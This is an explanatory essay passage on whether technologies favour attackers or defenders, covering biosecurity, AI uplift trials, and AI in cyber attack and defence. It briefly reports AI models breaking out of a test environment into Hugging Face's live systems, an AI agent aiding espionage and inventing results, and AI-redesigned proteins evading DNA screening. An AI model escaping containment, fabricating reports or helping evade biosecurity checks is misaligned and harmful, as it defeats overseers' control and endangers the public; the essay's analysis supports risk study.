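A product below 1 means the pair favours offence overall, because each country gets better value from attack than from defence relative to the other. The plains country then fortifies its borders, which raises the second ratio from 1/6 to 1 and the product to 3. Both countries now have reason to defend.

But the coastal country has a secret stock of contagious biological weapons, which it had never used because the disease would have spread back across the border. The new wall removes that fear, so although it makes the plains country safer from one neighbour, it also makes an attack by the other more likely.

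The example is contrived, and the essay acknowledges that it fails if many people still cross the wall. Multiplying the ratios also leaves out much of what keeps countries at peace, such as trade and the cost of war. Still, the shield and the wall both remove an attacker's reason for restraint. This is a serious problem for technology that rival states use against each other, but much less of one for a vaccine against a disease that a lone terrorist might release. The essay accepts that in such cases it makes sense to treat the same people as the defenders throughout.

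**Brain-computer interfaces**, which connect a brain directly to a computer, have several uses. Some people told Nielsen that the technology was obviously defensive because it might improve human thinking and put people on a more equal footing with future superintelligent AI. But a company or government might also use it to influence or even dominate its users.

People may also be thinking about different periods. The protection against superintelligence matters only if such AI arrives, while the interference could begin as soon as the devices are common. Nielsen thinks much will depend on choices developers make now, such as who owns the technology, how secure it is and whether open-source versions exist. If so, it may be possible to classify a particular design, but not brain-computer interfaces as a whole.

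**Vaccines** are the clearest of the five, and Nielsen thinks they reduce risk overall. The exceptions depend on who has them. Nielsen writes that invaders "supposedly" infected native populations with smallpox on purpose while relying on their own immunity. A country could plan something similar by vaccinating its own people before releasing a disease, which would make the vaccine part of the weapon. This worry mostly disappears if everyone can get the vaccine, so the criterion of spread matters a lot here. A secret military vaccine could deserve a different label from a published one with the same ingredients.

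**Geoengineering** means deliberately changing the climate on a large scale, for example by putting particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Many people see it as a possible protection against climate change. Nielsen says that Bostrom treated it as obviously offensive in 2019, but in the passage Nielsen quotes, Bostrom advised only against developing forms that would let "random individuals" drastically alter the climate on their own. That objection is about who might control the technology, so it doesn't apply to a system that only a large group of countries could operate.

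The climate scientist Alan Robock has raised a different objection, that geoengineering might disrupt the Indian monsoon and with it the food supply of a large part of the world. The same intervention would then cause both benefit and harm, possibly to different people. Restricting control to responsible governments would answer Bostrom's objection but not Robock's. There may also be no attacker, in which case asking who would bear the risk is more useful than asking whether geoengineering favours offence or defence.

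### Three replies to the disagreement

Buterin replies that a principle can hold even when some cases are hard to classify. This seems right about the principle. Nielsen gives fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft design as examples of technologies that clearly reduce risk, and people can support those without agreeing about geoengineering.

But Nielsen's clear examples are mostly technologies that already exist. He points out that the distinction is meant to judge the long-run effects of new technologies, for which the answer is often very complicated. Research funders mostly pay for new work, so a large share of the applications they receive may be borderline cases.

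It would be possible to find out how large that share is by giving the same applications to several reviewers and comparing their answers. A simple percentage of agreement would be misleading, however. Suppose two reviewers each classify 100 applications, calling 80 neutral, ten defence-favouring and ten offence-favouring. If they assigned those labels at random, they would still agree on about 66. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

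kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the reviewers agree on 70 applications, kappa is 0.04 / 0.34, or about 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. So labels with 70% agreement could carry very little information about the applications. Nielsen's evidence comes from conversations, which show that people disagree but not how often. There is some reason to expect low agreement in biology. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* questions whether specialists could agree even on indirect measures of an AI tool's danger, because they have long disagreed about which results of an experiment anyone could "reasonably anticipate".

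Nielsen responds that people should regularly re-evaluate whether a line of work reduces risk, and should get independent evaluations from diverse sources. The drones in Ukraine show why one assessment isn't enough, since a judgement made when only one side used them well would soon have been out of date. Diverse reviewers are also useful when experts disagree because of who holds the technology, since people from different countries are unlikely to trust the same governments.

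Even so, independent reviewers can share the same blind spots. Nielsen notes that in 2002 many people publicly worried about nanotechnology and fewer about superintelligence, and that by 2024 the reverse was true. He suspects that this shift changed what people counted as risk-reducing. A panel of ten experts in 2002 might have agreed and all missed the same danger. Repeated review also comes too late for some research, because a funder that changes its mind after publication can stop the next grant but can't withdraw the result.

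Nielsen wonders whether prediction markets could help. They would probably need narrower questions, such as whether a city's sewage monitoring will detect its next influenza season before its hospitals do, because no event would settle whether brain-computer interfaces "favour defence". He also suggests more historical surveys to find out which technologies had surprising consequences. These seem easier to carry out and would give reviewers something to compare new proposals with.

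In his April 2025 paper on AI and cyber conflict, Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 claims about the character of cyber conflict, then considered how AI might affect each. He found the field too complicated for one answer about whether AI will help offence or defence, and described his individual assessments as preliminary. But he thought people should try to push the balance towards defence whichever side was ahead.

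This is the most useful of the three replies for funders, because they can address the cause of the disagreement directly by choosing a design, without agreeing on a label. A funder can require that a new vaccine be available to everyone without deciding whether vaccines are offensive, and can prefer a brain-computer interface that the wearer can switch off without first classifying the technology.

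Answering Lohn's question still requires the criteria, since nobody can push the balance towards defence without a way to tell which changes favour it. But reviewers may be able to agree on which of two versions of a project is safer without agreeing on how to label the project, as with the flaw-finding tool in the 100-flaw example.

The approach works less well when no version of the project is safe. In his December 2024 essay, Nielsen discusses "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely difficult to defend against no matter what other technologies existed. If a project might discover one, changing who owns the result or who sees it first would probably not be enough, and the funder would have to decide whether to support the work at all.

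## Does biotechnology favour the attacker?

In August 2025 Casey Aveggio and three colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*. They concluded that biology currently gives attackers a distinct advantage. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarises their argument as five differences between the two sides:

- **Speed:** A contagious pathogen multiplies by itself, while people have to discover, test, approve, make and distribute a vaccine.
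- **Cost:** Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Vaccines for the world, stockpiles and response teams cost billions, and much of that cost never ends.
- **Choice of threat:** There are more than 1,500 known human pathogens, besides any that people might engineer. An attacker picks one, along with the time and place, but defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- **Tolerance for failure:** An attacker can fail and try again, whereas a single pathogen that gets past the defences could cause a global catastrophe.
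- **Access to tools and knowledge:** Defenders have more money and better laboratories, and can work openly. Attackers have to work in secret.

Only access favours defenders, and Aveggio's team thinks even that advantage may shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes it easier to use.

Four of the five differences favour the attacker, but they may not matter equally, so the count doesn't show the overall balance. If poor access stopped nearly every attacker, it could outweigh the other four. According to its subtitle, the study aims only to identify and describe "high-level asymmetries".

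The cost comparison also compares the cost of one pathogen with the cost of protecting everyone. Suppose an attacker spends $500,000 and the defence costs $5 billion. Dividing the attacker's cost by the defender's, as Glaser and Kaufmann do, gives a ratio of 1 to 10,000. But if only one such project in a thousand produced a working weapon, attackers would spend $500 million for each success, and the ratio would be 1 to 10. The $5 billion also protects people from natural outbreaks, so only part of it should count as the cost of defending against attack. Defence probably still costs more, but the raw figures exaggerate the difference.

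Others share RAND's view but add little independent evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study for the claim that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity. The Course Correct quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as seeing "an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology" that future technology might reverse. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, concludes that biological risks increasingly resemble a hybrid of nuclear and cyber risks.

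### What stops attackers

Very few groups have carried out a biological attack, even though some of those that tried had plenty of money. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed people on the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon, but Clarke (1999), in *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism*, writes that its attempts to use biological weapons failed. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* (2026) mentions Al Qaeda's efforts in Afghanistan, which never led to an attack, and the letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI blamed the letters on a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who would have had the training and equipment that most attackers lack.

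The Soviet Union built a massive complex in Kazakhstan to produce biological weapons, which suggests that a state can overcome the practical obstacles if it spends enough. Clarke reported that some people in 1999 considered the threat exaggerated, because biological weapons were too unpredictable and the only big programme had ended with the Soviet Union. Unpredictability probably restrains governments, since a contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it, but it may not restrain someone who wants to kill indiscriminately.

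An attacker has to acquire a pathogen, produce enough of it and expose people to it, and can fail at any of these stages. Past attempts are weak evidence about future ones, because only a handful are on record and most were made by people with much poorer tools than a biology student has now.

Attackers also have more to lose from a failed attempt than RAND's asymmetry suggests, because they must work in secret. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success and a 20% chance of leading to the attacker's arrest, and the attacker otherwise tries again. The chance of ever succeeding is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20), or about 9%. With no risk of arrest, an attacker who kept trying would eventually succeed. Police work and monitoring suspicious purchases can therefore affect the balance between attack and defence as much as medicine does.

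People disagree most about hands-on skill. Biologists often say that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) think safety assessments rely too much on this as a barrier. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. They also report that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance for producing a virus. They conclude that such models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

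The bomb-maker is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and he worked with chemicals rather than living things. The conversations with the models show that accurate instructions are available, but not how often beginners could follow them. The best evidence on how often they could comes from a trial that gave beginners a laboratory and left them to work things out.

### Defences that work on unknown pathogens

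RAND's asymmetries of speed and choice severely disadvantage defences that target a single pathogen. If doctors had vaccines for 1,400 of the 1,500 known pathogens, an attacker who knew this would choose one of the other 100. An air filter leaves no such gap among airborne pathogens.

| Defence | Does it work before anyone identifies the pathogen? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Air filtration | Yes, for airborne pathogens | Does little about spread between people standing close together |
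| Far-ultraviolet light | Yes, for most airborne pathogens | Less evidence from ordinary buildings, and the lamps can produce ozone |
| Protective masks | Yes, if people already have them | People have to wear them, and they have to fit |
| Early detection by sequencing | Yes, if laboratories read all the genetic material in a sample | Achieves nothing unless somebody acts on the warning |
| Fast vaccine platforms | No, but factories can be ready in advance | Testing and distribution still take time |
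| Screening of DNA orders | Only if the software recognises the order as dangerous | A buyer may find a supplier that doesn't screen |

Filtration has diminishing returns. In a room where the air mixes well, the concentration of infectious particles is roughly inversely proportional to how often clean air replaces the old. If ventilation does this twice an hour and a filter adds the equivalent of four more changes, the concentration falls to a third of its original level. A second filter of the same size lowers it only to a fifth of that level. A fixed budget is therefore often better spent on one filter for each of many badly ventilated rooms than on several for one room.

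Far-ultraviolet light can kill germs in the air while people are present, because its wavelength is too short to penetrate far into skin or eyes. It needs no fan and could treat a crowded room quickly. The lamps may have more potential than filters, but filters are easier to recommend now because they have been in common use for decades, while the lamps are still uncommon and researchers know less about their long-term effects.

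How well a mask protects its wearer depends heavily on fit. The American N95 standard requires the material to stop at least 95% of test particles, but if a tenth of the inhaled air leaks round the edges, the wearer breathes in about 14.5% of the particles instead of 5%.

In a separate report on physical defences, RAND (2025) argues that the United States needs practical ways to sustain critical functions in any biological emergency, however severe. Good masks for workers at water and power plants would be an obvious start. If a reusable mask cost $30, equipping ten million essential workers would cost $300 million. This is far less than the billions in RAND's cost comparison, but the masks would protect only part of the population.

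These measures work better together. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. Filters halve transmission in the buildings where 40% of it happens, and masks prevent 30% of what remains. Each person then infects 3 × 0.8 × 0.7 others, or about 1.7. In the tenth round of infection, one original case leads to about 180 new cases, compared with 59,000 without filters or masks.

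The outbreak is still growing, though. If a round takes five days, ten rounds take only seven weeks. Regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. So filters and masks would need to be more widespread than in this example, or vaccines would need to arrive much sooner.

Vaccine platforms based on mRNA could help defenders, because manufacturers can keep most of the process the same and change only the genetic instructions for each disease. In an article on the security website War on the Rocks (2026), an RNA biologist urges Congress to restore research funding that it recently cut and asks the Pentagon to make mRNA manufacturing a priority. The biologist's laboratory contributed to Moderna's Covid vaccine, and the biologist co-founded an organisation that promotes mRNA medicines. These ties are a reason for caution about the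 more optimistic claims, but the cuts do show that a defence can lose funding even after it has worked.

Screening DNA orders works earlier, by making dangerous material harder to obtain. Companies that manufacture DNA compare each order with known dangerous sequences. According to *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2026), researchers in late 2025 used AI design tools to rewrite dangerous proteins so that the proteins kept their function but most commercial screening programs missed their sequences.

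Companies can update their screening software to catch such designs, but attackers may then use new design tools to get round it. Screening therefore resembles the contest in Bono's model, where attackers keep adapting to what the defender does. By contrast, redesigning a protein does not help a virus pass through an air filter.

Broad defences therefore require less prior knowledge of the attack than specific ones, but often take longer to adopt. One factory can make vaccines for millions of people, whereas cleaning indoor air requires work in millions of rooms. Cleaner air would also prevent some ordinary influenza every winter, a benefit that RAND's cost comparison leaves out, so a school might reasonably pay for it even if no attack ever came.

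RAND's conclusion seems right for a skilled, well-funded attacker who chooses a contagious pathogen today, because most buildings lack these defences. It is less convincing for other attackers, though AI could change this by giving beginners the help they now lack.

### A trial with 153 beginners

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, help beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet and 76 to have access to the internet only. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

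Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample. The researchers left the models' safety classifiers off, so refusals were less likely to hide what the models could do.

Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of the three core tasks as their main measure. Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result gives no sign that AI helped people finish the sequence, but it is compatible with AI having cut their chances by about three-quarters or more than doubled them.

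The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they estimate that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They found stronger signs that AI helped with other tasks, particularly growing cells. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025), but the researchers compared success rates on four tasks. If AI had no effect on any of them, there would still be roughly a one in ten chance of at least one result that strong.

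The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the best single summary of the trial, though the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people finished.

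The participants' experience helps explain why AI did not help more. The models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials, and a beginner may not notice such errors. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show careful handling.

The trial partly supports both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although the researchers had expected this to be hard. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence, despite having a fully equipped laboratory. A real attacker would also have to set up the laboratory and obtain the materials, which the trial left out.

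### Newer models and more skilled users

The models in the trial are now old. They were mainly OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 series. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only the last 16 days and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last five. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. No published trial seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026.

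Later studies using computer-based tasks find larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners biology questions instead of laboratory work. Those with AI models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered. But they did worse than the AI models working alone, so they may have added mistakes or rejected good advice.

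Anthropic tested more skilled users in a trial described in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The trial asked 33 biologists of PhD level to plan a hypothetical biological catastrophe. Those who used AI scored 0.64 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. Anthropic reports that even the best plans were not fully viable. The company was assessing its own product, and a score for a written plan may be a poor guide to what the planner could do in a laboratory.

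These results suggest that AI helps more with knowledge than with manual work. They also suggest that experts may be the first people it helps to a dangerous degree, because they already have the practical skills and can recognise a wrong answer. Experts working in a laboratory are also the group researchers have tested least. Far fewer experts than beginners might want to carry out an attack, but each would need much less help.

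Automation could make manual skill less important. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) notes that automated laboratories can already carry out part of the design, build and test cycle. It argues that the risk depends on the AI model and also on users' expertise and intent, their access to equipment and the safeguards in place. The same model could therefore be fairly harmless to the public in one country and dangerous in another, where a laboratory accepts remote orders without checking its customers.

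### Why uplift to attackers is only half the answer

None of these studies measured how much AI helps people stop an outbreak, so even clear evidence that it greatly helps attackers would not show whether attackers or defenders had gained more.

Suppose AI makes attempts 1.5 times as common and each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed. Successful attacks then become 2.1 times as frequent. If AI also helps defenders detect outbreaks sooner and produce treatments faster, so that each attack does 60% less damage, total harm falls by 16%. If it reduces the damage per attack by only 30%, total harm rises by 47%. Nobody has reliable values for any of these quantities. Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 is for a typical laboratory task, not an attack.

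There are reasons to expect large benefits for defenders. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* describes AI as enabling vaccines, tests and treatments on demand. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense thinks AI could spot unusual patterns of disease across scattered records on people, animals and plants. Defenders also employ many more trained biologists than attackers do, so they should gain more from a tool that helps experts most.

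Defenders may benefit from AI more slowly than attackers. An attacker who gets a useful answer from an AI model can act on it the same day, whereas a company that designs a vaccine with the same model still has to test it on people, manufacture it and persuade the public to take it. Faster design does not shorten those later steps. AI could therefore plausibly shift the balance towards attackers in the next few years, even if it eventually helps defenders more.

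Controlling access to data might give defenders a lead. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra, a RAND researcher, proposes letting only legitimate scientists use the datasets most open to misuse, while large public projects produce more data for curing disease. Drug companies already keep much of their data private, so the proposal would mainly affect universities and other research institutes. It could also slow the vaccine research it is meant to protect, especially at small laboratories that find it hard to prove their credentials.

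The commission also regards the ability to evaluate AI models for biological risk as a defensive technology, and thinks the United States has badly underinvested in it. These evaluations should also measure how much a model helps defenders. For example, researchers could give a new AI model to half of a group of public-health laboratories, and measure how many days sooner than the other half they developed a reliable test for an unfamiliar but harmless virus. If researchers also repeated the trial with beginners using the same model, they could directly compare how much it helps each side.

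## Do AI hacking and security tools favour attackers or defenders?

Attackers and defenders in computer security often need the same help from AI, since both search for flaws in software, whereas in biology they mostly need different kinds of help. But once defenders find a flaw, they also have to install a fix on every machine that needs it.

### Is one way in enough?

Lohn gives nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. The first nine include the common claim that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to guard everything. The other nine include nearly the opposite claim, that an attacker has to get through every layer of defence.

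An attacker may be likely to get into a network but unlikely to complete the attack. Suppose a company has 20 possible entry points, and each independently has a 5% chance of being open to attack. The chance that at least one is open is about 64%. But the attacker usually has to do more than get in. If the attack requires four more steps to be completed unnoticed, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is only about 4%.

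The saying is most accurate when a single flaw leads straight to something valuable. Lohn's example is Heartbleed, which let attackers read other people's private information from web servers with few further defences in the way. The saying also fits criminals who can keep trying and don't mind which company pays them. It fits spies less well, because a spy who wants to stay inside a network for a year may have to break in again each time the defenders find and expel them.

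### Skill, management and Stuxnet

Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell University scholar of technology and security, argues in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) that the offence-defence balance exists only between particular adversaries with particular goals. She therefore denies that cyberspace as a whole favours attackers. She would measure the balance by comparing what each side stands to gain, minus its costs.

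The costs of attack and defence depend mainly on how complicated each side's goal is and how well it manages complicated technology. Slayton thinks attackers often appear to have the advantage because their goals are simpler and many defenders are badly managed. A large system may contain more flaws than anyone can find, which helps attackers in principle. But a well-run organisation can check its software before release, scan its systems continually and update them promptly. It also has complete access to its own computers, while an attacker can reach only parts of them.

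Attack becomes much harder when the aim is physical damage. Slayton's main case is the 2010 attack by Stuxnet, a program that the United States and Israel designed to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Slayton (2017), in *Author’s Response to Article Review 83*, estimates that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions. The attack set back Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months.

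The largest expense was intelligence. The attackers needed to know how Iran controlled the pressure in its centrifuges. Engineers often pass on such knowledge without writing it down, so spies on the ground had to obtain what hackers couldn't copy from a computer.

Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio would strongly favour the defence in the Stuxnet case, perhaps by ten to one. But Slayton thinks costs alone are misleading, because both sides seem to have valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year. At that value, a three-month delay could be worth up to $2.5 billion, several times what the attack cost. The attack could therefore have been worthwhile even though it cost far more than the defence. The calculation is crude, and Slayton believes Stuxnet probably made Iran more determined to enrich uranium.

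In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, Valeriano (2017) objected that Stuxnet was probably an outlier. The plant was a hardened target, cut off from other networks. Slayton replied that she had chosen the case because it was influential, not because it was typical. Its influence is a good reason to study it, but the case doesn't show that stealing data or locking a hospital's files is also expensive. She also calls her figures order-of-magnitude estimates, since successful intruders rarely reveal how many times they failed.

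In Slayton's analysis, skilled labour accounts for most of the cost of both attack and defence. AI could therefore change the balance by supplying skill cheaply to whichever side lacks it. It would help less with knowledge that nobody has recorded, such as how a particular plant runs its centrifuges.

### How AI might affect each side's advantages

Lohn considered how AI might affect each of his 18 arguments. The table lists the main effects he expects. The first nine rows cover defenders' advantages, and the last nine cover attackers'.

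| Existing advantage | How AI could help defenders | How AI could help attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders design their own networks | Small organisations could configure theirs as well as large ones do. | Attackers could trick an AI defender into making harmful changes. |
| Defenders can limit and survive damage | AI could identify risks that people overlook. | Automation removes manual controls and the skill to use them. |
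| Defenders can watch their networks | AI can read far more activity records than people can. | Attackers may learn to disguise their behaviour from it. |
| Defenders supply their own computing power | They can run larger models close to their data. | Attackers can still search public code on their own machines. |
| Attackers must get through every layer | Defenders could maintain more layers. | Attackers could move faster and try more often. |
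| Defenders outnumber attackers | AI defenders could share discoveries widely. | More people could become capable attackers. |
| Attacks take time | Some slow steps will stay slow. | Faster preparation gives less warning. |
| Attacks risk retaliation | AI may help to identify the attacker. | Attacks may contain fewer clues to the people behind them. |
| Most attacks are illegitimate | Little direct effect. | People may come to tolerate frequent attacks. |
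| Attackers need one success | Defenders could close most of the openings first. | Attackers could make many more attempts. |
| Attackers choose the victim | Fewer organisations would be easy targets. | Attackers could select victims more carefully. |
| Attackers choose the moment | Defenders could respond faster to new flaws. | Attackers could exploit brief opportunities. |
| Attackers choose the goal | Defenders gain little, since they already know their systems. | An AI agent could choose its goal once inside. |
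| Targets are easy to find | More attacks give more chances to trace attackers. | Little change, since targets are already visible. |
| Defenders need reliable systems | AI could test updates before installation. | Attackers can accept more errors. |
| Defenders have more bureaucracy | AI could answer officials' technical questions. | Faster attacks could outrun approvals. |
| Many programs share the same mistakes | Developers can tell AI to vary its designs. | One AI model could repeat a mistake in many programs. |
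| Many organisations depend on one component | AI could map these dependencies. | More complicated systems create more of them. |

Whether AI favours attackers or defenders depends largely on how well it works without supervision. Lohn wrote in April 2025 that it was often too unreliable for full autonomy. Seven months later, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to try to spy on roughly 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) say in a preprint, *Sovereign by necessity?*, that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. But only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the agent sometimes invented results, so people had to check its work.

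Attackers can tolerate such errors more easily than defenders can. An attacker who receives a false report loses some time, but a hospital whose AI wrongly disconnects a server may be unable to treat patients. While AI remains unreliable, this difference probably favours attackers.

### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

Lohn imagines a defender whose AI finds a million flaws and attack techniques, and an attacker whose weaker AI finds only a thousand. If even one of the thousand is missing from the defender's million, the attacker has a possible way in. But if the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one does, the attacker has nothing left to use. As in the 100-flaw example, the degree of overlap between the two sides' discoveries matters.

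Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone by itself, however. Defenders have to complete five steps:

1. **Find the flaw.** Attackers need to do this too.
2. **Confirm that it is real.** False reports waste the time of the people who maintain the software. Attackers also need to know that a flaw is real, so evidence that convinces a maintainer could help an attacker.
3. **Write a patch.** The patch has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else.
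4. **Ship it.** The maintainers review, test and publish the patch. Publication also shows attackers where the old version was weak.
5. **Install it.** The owner of every affected system has to apply the patch.

An AI tool that improves only the first two steps may favour attackers, because defenders still have three to complete. Suppose a program's maintainers can repair 10 flaws a week, and a new tool reports 50 a week. After ten weeks, 400 known flaws would be waiting for repair. A better search tool would lengthen the queue, but a tool that writes and tests patches could shorten it. Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI is finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

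Lohn observes that installing patches has historically taken much longer than writing them. Administrators have good reason to be careful, since a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines in 2024. He therefore expects AI to help more by testing updates than by writing them faster. Hardware flaws may remain a problem, because some are hard to patch and the patches for others slow the machine down.

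### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

A contest that ended in August 2025 tested how well AI can find and patch software flaws. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, teams had to build fully autonomous systems that used large language models on real open-source software. DARPA, the American military's research agency, planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code for the final. The seven teams' systems found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch.

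The systems therefore found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. DARPA has since reported 86% and 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The higher percentages fit a total of 63 planted flaws rather than 70, and ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* refers to 63 challenges in the final. With either total, the systems patched about four-fifths of the planted flaws they found.

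They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the Java flaws but none of those in C. This limitation is important because much of the basic software inside computers is written in C. The organisers could calculate a success rate only for the planted flaws, because nobody knows how many real ones the systems missed.

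DARPA gave the average cost of a successful task as about $152. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, tasks included demonstrating that a flaw exists, assessing a report and bundling results, as well as repairing flaws, so $152 is not the cost of a repair. In total, the systems used about $359,000 of computing power and AI services, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws they patched (43 planted and 11 real). One team working alone would probably pay less, because seven teams searched the same code, but the figure leaves out salaries and the cost of building the systems.

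DARPA then paid the finalists up to $10,000 per project to use their systems on important open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 flaws by the time the work ended in March 2026. DARPA also tracked how they dealt with each project's maintainers. This was a more realistic test than the final, because a patch only helps if the maintainers accept it.

Neither exercise did much to speed up patch installation. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes an official at ARPA-H, the American health research agency that supported the contest, who said that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 in other sectors. If writing the patch takes three of those 491 days, an AI system that writes it in 45 minutes still leaves a delay of about 488 days.

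### Simulated attacks in 2026

AI has also become much better at attack. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described tests on a realistic simulation of a company's network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that, over 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, though no public model finished it. A full attempt cost about £65.

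By July, some models could finish a simulated attack. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart compared Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, with leading closed models, whose developers don't publish the trained parameters. They tested the models on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through, and on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code.

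| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |
| Browser flaws that let the model run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average, for the strongest |

The evaluators switched off system-level safeguards on the closed models to measure the most those models could do, so an ordinary customer might get less help from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The March and July simulations may have differed in difficulty, so the results don't give an exact rate of progress.

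In a simulation without active defenders, nobody notices an attack, locks accounts or disconnects machines, so an attacker loses nothing by being conspicuous. This could matter a great deal, because the National Cyber Security Centre found that current models' attacks tend to be fairly easy to detect.

Suppose a model completes one in ten attempted attacks, as Kimi K3 did in the simulation. If nobody reacts, it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Now suppose defenders have a 50% chance of noticing each failure and shutting the attacker out for good. The chance of ever succeeding falls to 0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%, even with unlimited attempts.

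For a model that succeeds 65% of the time, the same calculation gives 79%. Defenders who react only after a failed attempt are therefore much less effective against the strongest models. To stop those models, defenders would have to detect and interrupt an attack in progress.

Exercises with human defenders have not measured this well either. In 2015 Slayton asked an organiser of a US National Security Agency exercise how many attempts a successful break-in usually took. The organiser said they hadn't counted, because recording every attempt would distract the participants. The organiser added that the exercise was designed for teaching and wasn't realistic enough to provide good data. Attempts by AI agents should be easier to count, since software can record each action automatically.

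An accident in July 2026 provided some real-world evidence. OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been running them with reduced safeguards in a test environment that it believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the weak isolation and the decision to reduce safeguards, rather than any intention by the models.

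They also argue that AI doesn't yet get attackers into organisations with sound basic security, because the campaigns seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems. The Hugging Face incident makes this less convincing, because they themselves report that the models found a previously unknown flaw, which prompt patching could not have closed.

### Organisations that are slow to patch

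*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* divides organisations into a leading edge and a trailing edge. Google, which belongs to the leading edge, used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The flaw was repaired before the affected version came out, so no user had to install a fix.

Trailing-edge organisations often have old software and too few security staff. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

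This neglect may have been fairly rational. Suppose an attack on a small manufacturer takes $5,000 worth of a skilled criminal's time and brings in $2,000 on average. The criminal will look for a better target. If AI reduces the cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable even though the manufacturer's defences are no worse.

The paper argues that a shortage of skilled attackers, rather than of vulnerable companies, has limited the number of attacks. Many people with the right skills can earn a good living legally in software, and the risk of arrest deters others. Investigators have often identified attackers from human habits, such as reusing malicious code. Lohn suggests such clues may become rarer as AI does more of the work.

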